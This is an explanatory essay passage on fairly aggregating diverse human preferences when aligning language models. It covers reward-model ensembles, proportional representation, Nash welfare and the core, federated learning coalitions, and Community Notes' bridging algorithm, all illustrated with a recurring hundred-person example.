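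The results for language models are less convincing. Kim and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on choices that GPT-4.1 made on behalf of groups with different preferences about expertise and style. For style, the worst-represented group got 50 percent of its fair share, compared with 38 percent under DPO. For expertise, the figures were 14 and 13 percent. GPT-4.1 also classified the trained model's answers, and the researchers say its errors may have obscured the effect. They describe the results as initial evidence that the method can work at this scale.

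A proportional mixture also gives many users answers they reject. If the model follows the exact proportions, a member of C gets a, their last choice, 55 percent of the time, and it helps them little that someone else in C got c. A user who asks the same question twice could also get contradictory answers. A mixture makes sense for stories or jokes, where people enjoy variety and a bad one does little harm, but much less sense for advice about whether to leave a marriage.

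The method doesn't need labels for communities, but the candidate responses still determine what counts as a group. Suppose the developers add a reworded copy of a, and people choose evenly between the two versions. Each version then has a ceiling of 50 percent, and together they make up 53 percent of the model's answers instead of 38. As with the Borda rule, a bloc can gain because the model happened to write the bloc's preferred answer twice. Only first choices count towards the proportionality axiom, so d gets no credit for being everyone's second choice.

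### Several reward models instead of one

Instead of training one reward model, a developer can train a few that disagree with each other about as often as people do. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) calls such a collection pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the share of reward models that prefer the first matches the share of people who do. Some reward models can count more than others toward this share. A collection's error is the squared difference between the two shares, averaged over pairs of responses.

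For the hundred people, calibration is perfect with three reward models that rank the answers as A, B and C do and have weights of 55, 30 and 15 percent. A single reward model that follows the majority on every pair has an error of 0.094. Two reward models that rank the answers as A and B do, with weights of 55 and 45 percent, reduce the error to 0.015, but neither ranks c above any other answer. The average error can therefore be low even when a small community is left out entirely.

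Finding a perfectly calibrated collection can take an impractical amount of computation, but the researchers prove that an approximate one can be small. The number of reward models needed grows only in proportion to 1 divided by the error allowed, however many people there are. They build the collection step by step:

1. They train the first reward model to match the share of annotators who chose each response, not just the majority's verdict.
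2. They calculate where the collection still differs from the annotators, and train another reward model on those differences.
3. They adjust the weights of all the reward models to reduce the error, then repeat the previous step.

On four datasets with several judgments per comparison, two to four reward models were enough to beat the lowest error any single majority-following model could achieve. The improvement levelled off at about six models. This comparison slightly favours the new method because the single model treats a 55 to 45 split as unanimous. An ordinary reward model also predicts the size of the split, and the experiment doesn't show whether several models would beat one that used those predictions. One dataset used scores from other models instead of human judgments.

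The researchers worry about reward models that take extreme positions. They prove that a developer can remove those that disagree with the population far more than necessary without losing much calibration. But in the example, C's ranking disagrees with a randomly chosen person on 66 percent of pairs, compared with 27.5 percent for the best single ranking. A developer who removed every reward model with more than twice the lowest possible disagreement would remove C's. The theorem guarantees little at such a strict threshold, and C's model would stay in at looser ones. Even so, a community can look like an outlier just because it is small and likes something other people don't.

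A developer could train one language model on each reward model. The system could then pick one of these language models at random for each request, in proportion to the weights, but this is a proportional mixture and has the drawbacks already described. It could also let the user choose a model, show the replies from all of them, or combine those replies into one. Halpern and colleagues add that on highly contested questions a neutral answer or a refusal may be safer than any of these, though the framing of a neutral answer can still be biased.

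### Choosing a few views to stand for many

A developer who wants to show users several answers at once must decide which ones to include. Voting theorists have studied a similar problem in electing committees. Their basic standard, justified representation, applies when a committee has k seats and at least 1/k of the voters approve of the same candidate. At least one of those voters must then approve of someone on the committee.

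*Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) applies this idea to written statements. People describe their views in their own words, and the process produces a short list of statements that represents those views in proportion to how many people hold them. A language model predicts how much each person would agree with a given statement, and it writes new statements that a chosen group of people should like. Earlier systems could only pick from statements that participants had submitted. In the example, nobody might submit d, because it is nobody's favourite, but a language model given everyone's views could write it.

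The fairness guarantee assumes that the language model does both jobs perfectly, so researchers must test separately how well it does them. Fish and colleagues found that the statements the model wrote for groups consistently received high agreement. Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) say in *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* that the earlier project produced five statements that faithfully represent the American public's views on how far chatbots should adapt to their users. A view held by fewer than a fifth of people is not guaranteed a place among five statements.

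Developers might also want to reduce many people's complete rankings to a few, for instance to decide which reward models to train. In *Proportionality in Ranking Compression*, Halpern, Liu and colleagues (2026) ask what is lost when n people's rankings are reduced to k. They allot one output ranking for every n/k people, rounding down, and consider three properties that the shorter list might preserve.

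| Property | What the k rankings preserve | Always possible? |
|---|---|---|
| Positional proportionality | How often people place an option in their top one, top two and so on | Yes |
| Solid-coalition proportionality | The support of people who put the same set of options at the top, in any order | Yes |
| Pairwise proportionality | How many people prefer one option to another | No |

If the hundred rankings are reduced to seven, each stands for about 14.3 people. C has 15 members, so c must come first in at least one of the seven. A and B disagree about the order of a, b and d, but all 85 of their members rank those three answers above c, so c must come last in at least five. If the hundred rankings are reduced to six, each stands for about 16.7 people, and C's 15 members are too few to guarantee a ranking with c first.

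The negative result is surprising, because pairwise proportionality seems like such a weak requirement. It can be impossible to satisfy whenever the shorter list has at least two rankings and the original has at least two more. The simplest proof has four people and two output rankings. If all four people prefer x to y, both output rankings must place x above y, and if two of them do, at least one must. Halpern and colleagues construct a cycle of these requirements, some unanimous and some not. No single ranking can meet every requirement in a cycle, so each output ranking must meet at least one of the non-unanimous ones. They then link four such cycles with further unanimous requirements, so that any ranking that met a non-unanimous requirement in all four would itself have to contain a cycle, which is impossible.

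This proof needs 24 options. A computer search found that pairwise proportionality is always possible with four people, two output rankings and up to seven options, so the failure may be rare when annotators compare only a few responses. Relaxing the property can make it meaningless. If a developer requires twice as many people for each guaranteed place, any ranking paired with its exact reverse satisfies the property, whatever people prefer.

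All three properties are possible together if people's preferences are single-peaked, meaning that it's possible to arrange the options along one line so that each person likes an option less the further it lies to either side of their favourite. Preferences about reply length are probably single-peaked. Pairwise and solid-coalition proportionality are possible together if preferences are single-crossing, meaning that it's possible to line up the people so that opinion on each pair of options switches at most once along the line.

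The hundred people's preferences are neither. Answer d is the second choice of three communities with different favourites, so on a line it would have to be next to a, b and c, but an option on a line has at most two neighbours. Contested questions that mix religion, politics and family life may often not fit on a line either. These results also assume complete rankings, while most annotators provide only a few comparisons. A developer would still have to turn the shorter list into working reward models.

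### Simulating people before the model answers

The methods described so far settle whose views count before anyone uses the model. In *For Questions of Ought, AI Could Use Some SAGE Advice*, Milli, Berker and colleagues (2026) propose settling this when a user asks a question. In simulation-augmented generation (SAGE), the model chooses a relevant population, such as the people of the user's country, and consults simulations of individuals from it. It then combines their views into a reply and tells the user whom it consulted and how representative the reply is. The user can choose a different population. Milli, Berker and colleagues intend SAGE for questions about what people ought to do or think, where they believe the main danger is that a model will steer users towards a conclusion instead of helping them reach their own.

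Consulting thousands of simulations for every question would be slow and expensive. *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation* (Kraiczy, Milli and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to consult only a few. A small, cheap model first predicts roughly what each simulated person would answer. An algorithm then picks k of them, as if people were pooling money to hire representatives.

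1. Each of the n people starts with a budget of 1, and each representative costs n/k.
2. At first, people will pay only for someone whose predicted answer is very close to their own. The algorithm gradually relaxes this standard.
3. As soon as the people willing to pay for a representative can afford the cost between them, the algorithm picks that representative and charges them.
4. It continues until it has picked k representatives, and the system asks only those k simulations for full answers.

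Suppose k is 4 and the candidates are the hundred people's favourite answers. Each representative needs 25 people's worth of support. Group A has enough for two who say a, and group B has enough for one who says b, which leaves each group with 5. Group C has only 15. The three groups together have exactly enough left for one more representative, and the first answer that all of them will tolerate is b. The result is two representatives who say a, two who say b, and none who says c. With seven representatives, one would say c.

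The same thing happened in one of the paper's examples, about whether pension managers may consider ethics when they invest. About 80 percent of the simulated people said yes. With four representatives, the other 20 percent were too few to be entitled to one. Two simpler ways of picking representatives did include dissenters, but failed the fairness test because they gave the majority too few places. Leaving out the minority is reasonable in an ordinary election, but a user who asks what people think about pension funds would surely want to know that one person in five disagrees. A system could add a dissenting view after meeting the proportional standard, or report the percentages.

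Kraiczy and colleagues prove that a slightly looser guarantee still holds when only a small random sample of the population is simulated. For a world of 8 billion people, ten representatives, three percentage points of slack in group size and a 5 percent risk of failure, they say roughly 9,000 simulations are enough, though the formula in their theorem gives about 16,000.

The researchers tested the selection step on simulations of 310 Americans discussing the 2024 campus protests and of Reddit users judging personal disputes. Their algorithm met the proportional standard more often than random selection or a common clustering method, for every number of representatives from three to ten. All three methods did worse as the number rose, perhaps because smaller groups are then entitled to a representative and prediction errors matter more. The researchers compared the chosen representatives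 with the full set of simulations, not with the real people, and left combining the answers into one reply for later work.

The value of the method therefore depends on how well simulations match real people. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports that its system correctly predicted which of two groups would score higher 84.3 percent of the time, compared with 76.8 percent for a statistical model based on demographics. This is useful for research, but the system still gets about one difference in six backwards. The paper also cites earlier work in which language models distorted the spread of opinion and exaggerated differences. Simulations built from interviews have done better, matching people's survey answers 85 percent as well as people match their own when they take the survey again, but someone has to interview each person first.

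Kraiczy and colleagues acknowledge that simulation errors may also be worse for some communities than others. Their guarantee depends on the worst-simulated person, so poor simulations of one small community weaken it for everyone. A community could have its full share of the representatives and still have its views caricatured. *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (2026) argues that nobody should simulate a population without its participation, or treat simulations of marginalised people as neutral technical results. Its argument is about government policy but applies at least as strongly to a chatbot that tells millions of users what a community thinks. Disclosing whom the model consulted helps only if users can tell a real person's view from a simulated one.

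### A different answer for each user

All these methods are meant to share one model fairly. A developer could instead personalise the model, so that members of A get a, members of B get b and members of C get c. Everyone then gets a utility of 1, which is better than every other outcome in the example.

This works well for matters of taste, such as whether to use bullet points, but is harder to do for values. Few users provide enough feedback to train a model of their own, so developers have to assume that people's preferences follow a few common patterns, or adjust only a small part of the model. Telling the model to answer as a member of some group is easier, but Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues cite evidence that the results are often inconsistent or stereotyped. For example, a Catholic who supports married priests might keep getting answers that assume Catholics oppose them.

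Personalised models may also narrow what people see. A member of C who only reads c may never learn that 85 of the hundred people rank it last, or that everyone could live with d. Halpern and colleagues give this risk of echo chambers as one reason for keeping their collection of reward models small, but they don't measure how large it is. A personalised model could reduce the risk by explaining other views when they are relevant. People already choose newspapers and friends that agree with them, so refusing to personalise a model won't necessarily broaden what they read.

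Personalisation can't help when people need a common answer. If the hundred people live in one town and its public helpline has to answer questions about a disputed holiday, giving each caller the answer they like would leave the town without a common policy.

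## When a coalition would do better without the others

A community that has to share a model can compare what it gets from the shared policy with what it could get by controlling only its own share of the decisions. If 30 people out of a hundred would be better off deciding 30 percent of the answers themselves and giving up all influence over the other 70 percent, they have a strong complaint. The core is the set of outcomes that give no group such a complaint.

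### Which coalitions can block a policy

Suppose a coalition with a share s of the people may direct a share s of the model's probability. The coalition blocks a policy if it could use that share to give each member more utility than the policy does. A policy is in the core if no coalition blocks it.

In *Fair mixing*, Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin (2017) describe this as a matter of ownership. Each of n people owns 1/n of the decision power, and any group can pool its shares and object to a proposed mixture of outcomes. For example, a public television station might divide its airtime between languages. If 10 percent of the audience speak a minority language and the station broadcasts nothing in it, those viewers can object that a tenth of the airtime would be worth more to them than the whole current schedule.

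*Optimal Budget Aggregation with Star-Shaped Preference Domains* (2024) assumes the worst case, in which all the probability that a coalition doesn't control goes to something its members find worthless. In the example of the hundred people, everyone's last choice is worth nothing to them. A coalition that acts alone therefore gets s times the utility of the answer it picks.

If the model always answers a, B gets 0.1. B could use its own 30 percent to give answer b and get 0.30 × 1 = 0.30, so it blocks the policy alone. C also blocks it, since C gets nothing from a and could get 0.15 from c. The proportional mixture of a, b and c isn't in the core either, because all hundred people would gain by switching to d together.

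Nobody blocks "always d". A could get 0.55 on its own, but "always d" already gives it 0.6. A and B together would direct 85 percent of the probability, but no mixture of answers is worth more than 0.6 to both, so at least one of them would get 0.51 or less.

The worst-case assumption makes it difficult for a coalition to block a policy. If B took its 30 percent and the model kept answering a the rest of the time, B would get 0.37, rather than the 0.30 it gets in the worst case. A coalition that blocks a policy under this assumption would therefore gain no matter what the others did.

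The result also depends on how good the compromise is. If d is worth only 0.5 to everyone, A blocks it, since 0.55 is more than 0.5. B and C still block a, while A blocks b and c, which are worth 0.1 and 0 to A. No single answer is then in the core, so the developer needs a mixture. Elections have the same difficulty. *Ordinal Lindahl Equilibrium for Voting* (2026) notes that when voters choose a committee or a list of public projects, there isn't always an outcome in the core. To guarantee an outcome in the core, a language model must therefore be able to give different answers on different occasions.

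### Why maximising Nash welfare leads to the core

Nash welfare is the product of everyone's utilities. For the hundred people, the product includes A's utility 55 times, B's 30 times and C's 15 times. Larger groups count for more because each member adds a factor, but the product falls to zero if anyone gets nothing. The policy with the highest Nash welfare depends on the value of the compromise.

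| Value of d to everyone | Policy with the highest Nash welfare | Utility for A | Utility for B | Utility for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | always d | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | a 18%, d 82% | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| 0.2 | a 57%, b 31%, c 12% | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.15 |

In the middle row, A gets 0.59, which is more than the 0.55 it could get alone, so it no longer blocks the policy. B and C get less as a result, but each still gets more than 0.4. The maximin rule would still select d, leaving A with a valid objection. When d is a poor compromise, the best policy excludes d and is close to proportional representation.

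The policy with the highest Nash welfare is always in the core, and the proof is short.

1. Compare this policy with any rival, and imagine moving a tiny amount of probability from the policy to the rival.
2. Maximising a product is the same as maximising the sum of the logarithms. The logarithm of a person's utility changes in proportion to (utility under the rival / utility under the current policy) − 1.
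3. The current policy is the best, so these changes can't add up to more than zero. The ratio of rival utility to current utility is therefore at most 1 on average across the population.
4. Now suppose that a coalition with a share s of the people could block the policy by using the rival. For each member, s multiplied by the rival utility would be more than the current utility, so the ratio would be above 1/s.
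5. These members make up a share s of the population, so they alone would raise the average ratio above s × 1/s = 1. Nobody's ratio is negative, so the other people can't bring the average back down. This contradicts step 3.

In the middle row of the table, A would need a ratio above 1/0.55, or about 1.82, to block the policy. Even if the model always answered a, A's ratio would be only 1/0.59, or about 1.69.

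This argument comes from research on how groups should share public goods. In *The Core of the Participatory Budgeting Problem*, Fain, Goel and Munagala (2016) proposed the core as a standard of fairness for residents who decide together how to spend public money. *Funding Public Projects* (2020) recommends maximising Nash welfare when people pay for shared projects voluntarily. Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin prove that when people simply like or dislike each outcome, maximising Nash welfare leaves everyone who takes part better off than if they had stayed away. That would matter to a community deciding whether to contribute feedback. But they also show that people can gain by misreporting what they like.

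Nash welfare avoids one weakness of the maximin rule because it doesn't require comparing one group's utilities with another's. Multiplying all of A's utilities by ten multiplies the product by a constant and doesn't change which policy is best. Nash welfare is also less sensitive to one person with extreme tastes. In the earlier example, adding such a person to the hundred made the maximin rule replace d with a much worse answer, but d would still have the highest Nash welfare.

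The zero point still matters. When d is worth 0.5, raising all of A's utilities by one point would make the rule stop giving answer a altogether, because A's gain from it would look small compared with what A already had. To get the guarantee, developers have to set each person's zero at the answer worth least to that person, and preference data doesn't show where that zero is.

Caiata, Blair and Larson (2026) object in *Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits* that utility is the wrong thing to share. They give the example of two children who both like the front seat of a car best, then the back right, then the back left. If one always sits at the back right while the other alternates between the front and the back left, the two may enjoy their rides equally overall, but only one of them ever sits in front. The researchers therefore maximise the product of people's decision shares, where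 a person's decision share is the probability that the outcome is that person's favourite.

For the hundred people, this gives the proportional mixture, which all of them like less than d. On the researchers' 0-to-1 scale of procedural fairness, "always a" scores 0.55 and "always d" scores 0, because d is nobody's favourite. Caiata and colleagues accept such losses of utility to give everyone an equal voice. They cite research on people who left traffic court angry that the judge hadn't listened, even though the judge had dismissed their case. This suggests people value being heard, but picking answers by lottery doesn't involve listening to anyone's argument either.

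### A fair lottery over written statements

A real model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, rather than choosing from four fixed answers. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (Blair and Larson, 2025) extends the core to this process, for a group that wants a statement reflecting its members' opinions.

1. A language model represents each participant, with that person's written opinion in its prompt. The probability it gives to each possible next token measures how well the token fits the person's view.
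2. The possible tokens form a branching tree, and each path through the tree is a complete statement. A participant's utility for a statement is the probability that their model would write it, which is the product of the probabilities along the path.
3. A program finds the lottery over complete statements that has the highest Nash welfare.
4. The program turns this lottery into a probability for each next token. It divides the total probability of the statements that continue with that token by the total probability of all the statements that are still possible.

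Suppose the lottery gives three statements probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 percent, and only the first two begin with "Parents". The program writes "Parents" 80 percent of the time. It then continues with the first statement in 62.5 percent of those cases (0.5/0.8), so the first statement appears 50 percent of the time overall, as intended.

Blair and Larson say a coalition blocks a policy if none of its members would lose and at least one would gain. This condition is slightly easier to meet than requiring everyone to gain, but the proof for Nash welfare still works. To test a policy, they give each coalition its proportional share of the probability and calculate the largest factor by which the coalition could multiply all its members' utilities. Any coalition with a factor above 1 can block the policy. In the hundred-person example, B has a factor of 3 against "always a".

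The test used simulated participants and a small tree with three possible tokens at each of four steps, which makes 81 statements. One setting controlled polarisation, or how strongly each participant preferred some tokens to others. For the policy with the highest Nash welfare, the largest factor stayed at 1 however polarised the participants were. A utilitarian policy, which always writes the statement with the highest total utility, became very easy to block as polarisation increased. A uniform policy, which writes every statement equally often, became steadily easier to block.

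The example of the hundred people helps explain both failures. If d is worth 0.5 to everyone, the total utility is 58 for a and 50 for d, so a utilitarian policy always answers a and C gets nothing. A uniform policy answers c, which 85 people like least, as often as d. If d is worth 0.6, the uniform policy gives each community 0.425, but if all hundred people agreed on d, each would get 1.41 times as much.

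Since the theorem guarantees the result for Nash welfare, the experiment is more informative about the other two policies. The experiment also doesn't test whether the utilities match what people want. A person may agree with a statement that their model gives a low probability, perhaps because it's long or phrased in an unfamiliar way. Blair and Larson checked this with 42 people who had written about abortion and rated five statements. A model's probabilities, averaged over the tokens in each statement, matched people's ratings better when the model was given more of their opinion. Even with the full opinion, the correlation was fairly low.

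The number of possible statements also grows exponentially with their length. To keep that number manageable, the researchers suggest choosing blocks of several tokens at a time, but then the guarantee covers only the statements that remain in the tree. They prove that Nash welfare can fall by any factor if the shorter list omits a statement that everyone values, as a list with a, b and c but not d would.

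The guarantee applies to the lottery, not the statement people finally receive. This matters less for a model that answers the same question thousands of times than for a group that meets once and needs one text. Blair and Larson have no core guarantee for a single statement. Instead, they search for a statement that suits the least satisfied participant. In one set of tests, their best search method beat choosing the best of four ordinary drafts, but in another, choosing the best of 50 drafts worked better. They recommend using the statements as material for discussion, not as binding decisions.

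### Core-stability in federated learning

Federated learning lets hospitals or companies train a model together without sharing their raw data. A central server sends the current model to each participant, which trains it on its own data and returns only the changes. The server averages these changes, updates the model, and sends it out for another round.

*Fairness in Federated Learning via Core-Stability* (Ray Chaudhury, Li and colleagues, 2022) applies the core to this process. A group's utility is a constant M minus the model's average error on the group's data. The paper's method, CoreFed, maximises the product of the groups' utilities. It divides each group's changes by that group's utility before adding them up, so the groups the model serves worst have more influence on the next version. A weighted version can give larger groups more influence.

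The blocking condition looks the same as before, but it means something different in federated learning. A coalition with a third of the people controls only a third of the probability in the lottery, while a group that leaves federated learning can train a whole model. If there are three groups, under core-stability one of them can object only when its own model would be more than three times as good as the shared one. A group that could double its utility by leaving would therefore want to leave but have no valid objection.

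Ray Chaudhury and colleagues show that no smaller factor would always work. Suppose n groups each have a different ideal model, and their utilities from any model add up to 1. With any shared model, some group gets at most 1/n, although it could get 1 from its own ideal model. Core-stability is therefore better understood as a standard of fairness than as a prediction that everyone will stay.

The researchers argue that it also stops a group with poor data from dominating the others. Suppose one model has errors of 1, 1 and 1,000 for three groups, and another has errors of 10, 10 and 900. The second has a lower average error and a lower worst error, but it makes the first two groups' errors ten times as large to reduce the third's by a tenth. Whether the first two groups can block it depends on M. If M is just above 1,000 for everyone, switching to the first model raises their utility by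 only about 1 percent, so they have no valid objection. If M for each of them is just above 10, their own largest error, they can block the second model. Someone therefore has to choose the zero point for utility, as with Nash welfare in general.

In one experiment, three groups trained an image classifier. Compared with ordinary averaging, CoreFed raised the worst-served group's utility from 0.25 to 1.63, while the other two groups' utilities fell slightly, from 3.25 to 3.17 and from 3.46 to 3.32. In a test with ten groups, six gained and four lost.

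These results are encouraging, but they don't show that the trained models were in the core. Ray Chaudhury and colleagues compared CoreFed's models only with those from ordinary averaging, whereas being in the core depends on how a model compares with every possible model. They prove that CoreFed finds a core-stable model for simple methods such as linear regression. For deep neural networks, which include language models, they prove an approximate guarantee that covers only alternative models with similar parameters, so it doesn't cover a community that would train a very different model for itself.

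### When sharing data reduces errors

In *Model-sharing Games*, Donahue and Kleinberg (2020) study hedonic games, in which players can leave their group and each cares only about who else is in it. A division into groups is core-stable if no set of players would all rather form a new group together. Gains are not scaled down for a coalition's size, so any improvement is a reason to leave.

Suppose three hospitals, Elm, Fir and Oak, each want to know how long their own patients take to recover on average. If a hospital has few patients, its estimate will have a large random error. It can reduce this error by combining its estimate with those of the other hospitals, but this adds bias if their patients recover faster or slower than its own. The combined estimate weights each hospital's estimate by its number of patients.

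The next table uses the numbers from Donahue and Kleinberg's examples. Each cell gives the expected squared errors for Elm, Fir and Oak, in that order.

| Grouping | 5 patients each | Elm and Fir 5, Oak 25 | 25 patients each |
|---|---|---|---|
| All separate | 2, 2, 2 | 2, 2, 0.40 | 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 |
| Elm with Fir, Oak alone | 1.5, 1.5, 2 | 1.5, 1.5, 0.40 | 0.7, 0.7, 0.4 |
| Fir with Oak, Elm alone | 2, 1.5, 1.5 | 2, 1.72, 0.39 | 0.4, 0.7, 0.7 |
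| All together | 1.3, 1.3, 1.3 | 1.55, 1.55, 0.41 | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 |

With five patients each, every hospital does best when all three share, an arrangement called the grand coalition. With 25 each, every hospital does best alone. For M hospitals with n patients each, the error in this example is

1 + (10/n − 1) / M.

A larger group reduces the error when n is below 10, where the part in brackets is positive, and increases it when n is above 10. The threshold of 10 is the variance among a hospital's own patients divided by the variance among the hospitals' true averages.

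When Oak has more patients than the others, it would do best with just one small hospital, but Elm and Fir would each do best with the other. The only stable arrangement pairs Elm with Fir and leaves Oak alone. In the grand coalition, Oak's 25 patients would pull the shared estimate towards Oak's average, and all three hospitals would do slightly worse than in the stable arrangement.

These results assume that every member of a group uses the same estimate. Donahue and Kleinberg also let each hospital mix the shared estimate with its own, in the proportion that minimizes its error. Their formula gives the following errors when all three hospitals share an estimate and mix it this way.

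| Patients at Elm, Fir and Oak | Errors in the stable grouping with one fixed estimate | Errors if all share and adapt |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5 | 1.33, 1.33, 1.33 | 1.11, 1.11, 1.11 |
| 5, 5, 25 | 1.50, 1.50, 0.40 | 1.01, 1.01, 0.34 |
| 25, 25, 25 | 0.40, 0.40, 0.40 | 0.32, 0.32, 0.32 |

In all three cases, the grand coalition is now stable. A hospital with plenty of data can rely mostly on its own estimate and still learn a little from the others, so it no longer has to leave to avoid their bias.

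Simple mixing doesn't always keep the grand coalition together. In another example, three members have 30 samples each and a fourth has 300. With the best mixing, each small member has an error of 0.280 in the grand coalition but 0.278 if the three share without the large one, so they leave. If members can instead choose a separate weight for every other member's estimate, the small members' error in the grand coalition falls to 0.269 and they stay. This full customisation always makes the grand coalition stable, because a member can give any unhelpful partner a weight of zero.

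Donahue and Kleinberg assume that members know how much data they have, but not how far they differ from the others. But a community often knows it's unusual. If Fir treated only elderly patients, it would expect more bias from sharing than the formula implies, and it might leave a group that looks stable in the table.

### Paying members to stay

Payments can also change who wants to work together. In *Stable and Budget-Feasible Coalition Formation for Clustered Federated Learning*, Hasan (2026) studies a coordinator who trains a separate model for each group and pays the members, but can't pay them more than the group's model is worth after costs.

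If each group splits its surplus equally, participants may never stop switching groups. Hasan instead gives every pair of participants a value, which is positive if they help each other and negative if they don't. A participant's payoff is the sum of its values with the other members of its group. Both members of a pair receive the same value, so whenever a participant gains by moving, the total of all pair values within groups rises by the same amount. There are only so many ways to form groups, so the moves must eventually stop.

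Hasan tested the idea on five datasets, using four simulated participants who trained image classifiers. Putting everyone in one group produced 26.4 percent less surplus on average than the best grouping. With equal splitting, three of the five experiments had no stable grouping, and participants kept switching groups in a cycle. The pair values led to the best grouping every time. In three experiments, the best grouping had all four participants training alone, and in the other two, it had one pair training together and the remaining two participants training alone.

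A large shared model can thus be a poor choice when participants' data differs greatly. But Hasan's finding comes from a setting where accurate models were worth a lot compared with their costs. When accuracy was worth less, the stable grouping sometimes produced less surplus than the best one, by up to 22.5 percent. This kind of stability is also weaker than the core. It rules out only moves by one participant at a time, so two dissatisfied participants might still gain by leaving together.

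### Can a community leave a language model?

A small language community faces roughly the same trade-off as the hospital in the example. A model trained only on the community's own text will make many mistakes because it has too little data, while a model shared with larger communities will have learned more but may answer in line with their customs. Adapting a shared model can give the community some of that broader knowledge and some answers that fit its own customs.

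The analogy is weaker when communities disagree about what a shared model should say to everyone. Elm doesn't mind what estimate Oak uses, but adapting separate copies of the model won't settle what A and C's town should have its public helpline say. A community that leaves may get a better model for its members, while the old model keeps answering everyone else's questions about those members.

Few communities could train a large model from scratch, but adapting one whose parameters are public is much cheaper. In the study of state media by Waight and colleagues, 6,400 documents were enough to shift an open model's answers about Chinese politics. That result doesn't show how much text a community would need for a model that serves it well. An adapted model also keeps much of what it learned from other people's text, so the community has only partly separated from them. The community will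 also depend on some company to release the next version of the model.

Leaving also hurts some members more than others. When Elm and Fir have 5 patients each, Oak has 25, and all three share and adapt, leaving raises Oak's error from 0.34 to 0.40. If Elm leaves to work alone, its error rises from 1.01 to 2. Oak's departure would also raise Elm's and Fir's errors to 1.33, even if they stayed together. Oak, unlike Elm, can therefore credibly threaten to leave unless the others accept its terms.

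The same imbalance could bring back capture. Suppose that d is worth 0.6, and that community A could get 0.9 by training its own model, which would always answer a but be slightly less capable. To keep A, the developer must answer a at least 75 percent of the time. That leaves at most 25 percent for d, so C gets at most 0.15. If C is too small to train a model worth more than that, it will stay even if the developer treats it badly.

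In the core of a lottery, C has a claim to 15 percent of the probability whether or not it could build a model. A real right to leave gives a community only what it can achieve outside. Hasan's analysis excludes the weakest participants, because the coordinator admits only those who could cover their costs alone. When accuracy was worth less, two of the five experiments failed this test because of a single participant. For such communities, the formal claim in the core is worth more than the freedom to leave, but someone has to make the developer honour it.

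Even formally, the core guarantees C only 0.15 of the utility it would get from its favourite answer, and it would guarantee a community with 2 percent of the people only 0.02. Nash welfare often gives small groups more than this, as it does when d is a good compromise, but the core alone doesn't require it.

A veto can also protect people who are unable to leave. *Policy Aggregation* (2024) applies the proportional veto core, which lets x percent of the people veto x percent of the alternatives, to the choice of a policy. For example, 60 percent of the people can block an alternative if they all prefer at least 40 percent of the alternatives to it. The method needs only rankings, so nobody has to measure utilities or choose a zero point for them. *Regularizing the Veto Core* (2026) studies versions with a setting that adjusts the balance between minority protection and majority power.

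With only four answers, C can't veto a alone. Because C has 15 percent of the people, it would have to prefer 85 percent of the answers to a, but the three it likes better make up only 75 percent. B and C can't veto a together either. They have 45 percent of the people, so they would both have to prefer the same 55 percent of the answers to a, but they agree only on b and d, which make up 50 percent. If there were seven answers and a was still C's last choice, C could veto it alone. But if one of the seven was a reworded copy of a that C liked almost as little, C could veto a but not the copy.

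## Finding answers that opposed groups both accept

A community with a veto can block an answer, but it still needs other people's support to get one it can accept. Several systems search people's votes and comments for answers that opposed groups will both support. The best known, Community Notes and Polis, don't require information about anyone's politics or religion, because they use the votes to identify who tends to disagree with whom.

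### Four kinds of agreement

A compromise is an answer that people accept although they would prefer another. Answer d is a compromise because all hundred people in the example ranked it second. In a consensus, everyone agrees that the same answer is right.

In an overlapping consensus, a term from the philosopher John Rawls, people support the same thing for different reasons. Suppose all three communities want schools to teach about several religions. A may hope pupils will learn to respect its faith, B may think believers should understand one another, and C may see religion as part of history. They agree without any of them giving anything up, and Rawls thought such agreement would last longer than a truce, which either side may abandon once it grows stronger.

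Bridging means ranking items by the support they get from people who usually disagree. It doesn't require everyone's support. An item that 60 percent of each side likes can rank above one liked by 90 percent of one side and nobody on the other. A rating doesn't show why someone approves, so a high bridging score could come from a compromise, a consensus or an overlapping consensus.

### How Community Notes scores a note

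Community Notes is a feature of the social network X, where it began in 2021 under the name Birdwatch. Volunteers write short notes that correct or add context to posts, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). X shows a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the original algorithm, which predicts the rating that person u gives to note n as

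μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n.

- μ reflects how readily people rate notes as helpful in general.
- i_u, the rater term, reflects how lenient this person is.
- f_u is the person's viewpoint and f_n is the note's slant. Their product raises the prediction if both have the same sign and lowers it if they have opposite signs.
- i_n, the note term or intercept, is the helpfulness that leniency and viewpoint don't explain. The algorithm judges the note by this number alone.

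The program calculates all these numbers from the ratings, in five steps.

1. It leaves out people who have rated fewer than 10 notes, and notes with fewer than five ratings.
2. It looks for the values that make the squared prediction errors small. It also adds a penalty for large values, which is five times as heavy on μ, i_u and i_n as on the viewpoints and slants.
3. It provisionally labels a note helpful if its intercept is at least 0.40 and not helpful if it is −0.08 or lower. Notes in between need more ratings.
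4. It drops raters whose early ratings matched these labels less than 66 percent of the time, along with people who wrote too many poor notes. In the original data, this removed about half the raters.
5. It fits the model again to the remaining ratings and assigns the final labels.

Suppose the hundred people rate two notes. Members of A have a viewpoint of +1, members of B and C have −1, and μ and the rater term add up to 0.2 for everyone.

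| | Partisan note | Bridging note |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful ratings from A | 50 of 50 | 16 of 20 |
| Helpful ratings from B and C | 0 of 10 | 16 of 20 |
| All helpful ratings | 50 of 60 (83%) | 32 of 40 (80%) |
| Slant | 0.50 | 0 |
| Intercept | 0.30 | 0.60 |

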